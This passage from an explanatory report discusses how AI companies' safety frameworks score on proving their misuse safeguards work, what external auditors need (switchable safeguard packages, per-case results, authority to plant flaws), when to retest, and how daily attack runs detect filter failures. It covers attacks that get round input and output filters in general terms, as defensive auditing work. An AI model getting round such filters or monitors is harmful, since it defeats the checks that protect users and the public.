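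The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve would have scored 54%. The criteria closest to a test of sufficiency had much lower ceilings:

| Criterion | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that measures against misuse meet their thresholds | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon |
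| Outside verification of those measures | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
| Measurable thresholds for those measures | 10% | Not listed |
| Commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All twelve |

Amazon and Microsoft scored 25% on the proof criterion, meaning that their frameworks partly address it with little detail. They earned that score by promising to evaluate their models again with the safety measures in place. This is the right kind of test, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that showed its measures were sufficient. OpenAI listed possible tests without committing to them. Meta committed to stress-testing, but only for models it was not considering for external release.

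The third row of the table helps explain the first. No framework contained a clear, measurable limit on failures, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the safeguards succeed. Without such a limit, a company can't prove that its package is sufficient, however many test attacks it runs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also had clauses that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so a rival's weak package could lower the standard they had to meet.

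The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn points for a threshold that was far too high. They acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree on some scores, and that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework.

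Some of the documents are also out of date. The study used Anthropic's framework of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can check using the frameworks than of how safe each company's products are. That limit matters more now that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer ways to violate its framework.

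### What an auditor needs

To reach the verdicts in the first table, an auditor needs more than documents:

- **A configurable copy of the package.** The auditor must be able to switch each measure on and off and control what happens to the inputs it would have judged. With access only to the public product, an auditor can test whether the package is sufficient, but not which measures it needs.
- **Results by case and by measure.** Totals for each measure don't show how often two measures miss the same cases, so the auditor needs the individual records.
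- **The model version on every call.** If a supplier updates the model halfway through a test, the results mix two packages. The log should also record the version and settings of every filter.
- **Authority to plant flaws.** The auditor needs it to measure what share of flaws the company's own testers and monitors find. The people doing the searching mustn't know what has been planted, so permission has to come from someone above them.

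The auditor should also bring attacks that the company hasn't seen.

The Illinois law gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. It doesn't mention a working copy of the system or the right to plant flaws. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes test records, but the law only requires enough access for a compliance audit, and checking whether a company followed its own framework may not involve attacking the product.

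Companies have good reasons to limit access. A copy with its protections switched off is more dangerous than the public product, and successful attacks are valuable to criminals. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on company premises and restrict them from taking notes or copying and removing material. Auditors can run a removal test on the premises, but under a complete ban on taking records away, nobody could recalculate the results later. As a compromise, the auditor could take a list of numbered cases and their outcomes and leave the text of the attacks behind.

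### When to test again

A verdict applies to one package in one setting, so an audit report should list the changes that would invalidate it.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, or further training of the current one | The full package, then each measure whose verdict the company relies on |
| New filter setting, order of measures or response to a breakdown | The full package on harmful and harmless requests, then the measures that back up the changed one |
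| Measure added or removed | The new package, then each remaining measure |
| New tools, languages, users or forms of access | Any new route to harm, after revising the claim sheet |
| Newly published attack, incident or near miss | The full package against that attack and variations on it |
| New threshold or newly available substitute | Old results against the new threshold; packages that contain the substitute |

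A new model version is the most obvious trigger, since Yang found that failure rates can change a great deal between versions. But the last row shows that a verdict can change even if the product stays the same.

Existing commitments focus on the model. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's 2025 framework full marks for how often it required evaluations, because it limited both the time and the increase in computing power between them. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The South Korean company Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. In Illinois, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

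These triggers could miss a change that makes a package insufficient. For example, loosening the input filter in A + C leaves the model's capabilities and training the same. A retest rule therefore has to cover changes to any part of the package.

A company can also run a short test every day to catch changes that nobody reported. If the invented company sent the same 300 attacks to A + B each morning, it would expect two or three harmful completions. If the output filter crashed overnight, the number would jump to about 24 and the company would notice at once. If the package slowly got worse, from 8 harmful completions per 1,000 attacks to 12, the daily average would rise only from 2.4 to 3.6, which is hard to tell from chance on any one morning. The company would have to combine the results of many days, or repeat the full test on a fixed schedule, to discover that the package had crossed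 its threshold.
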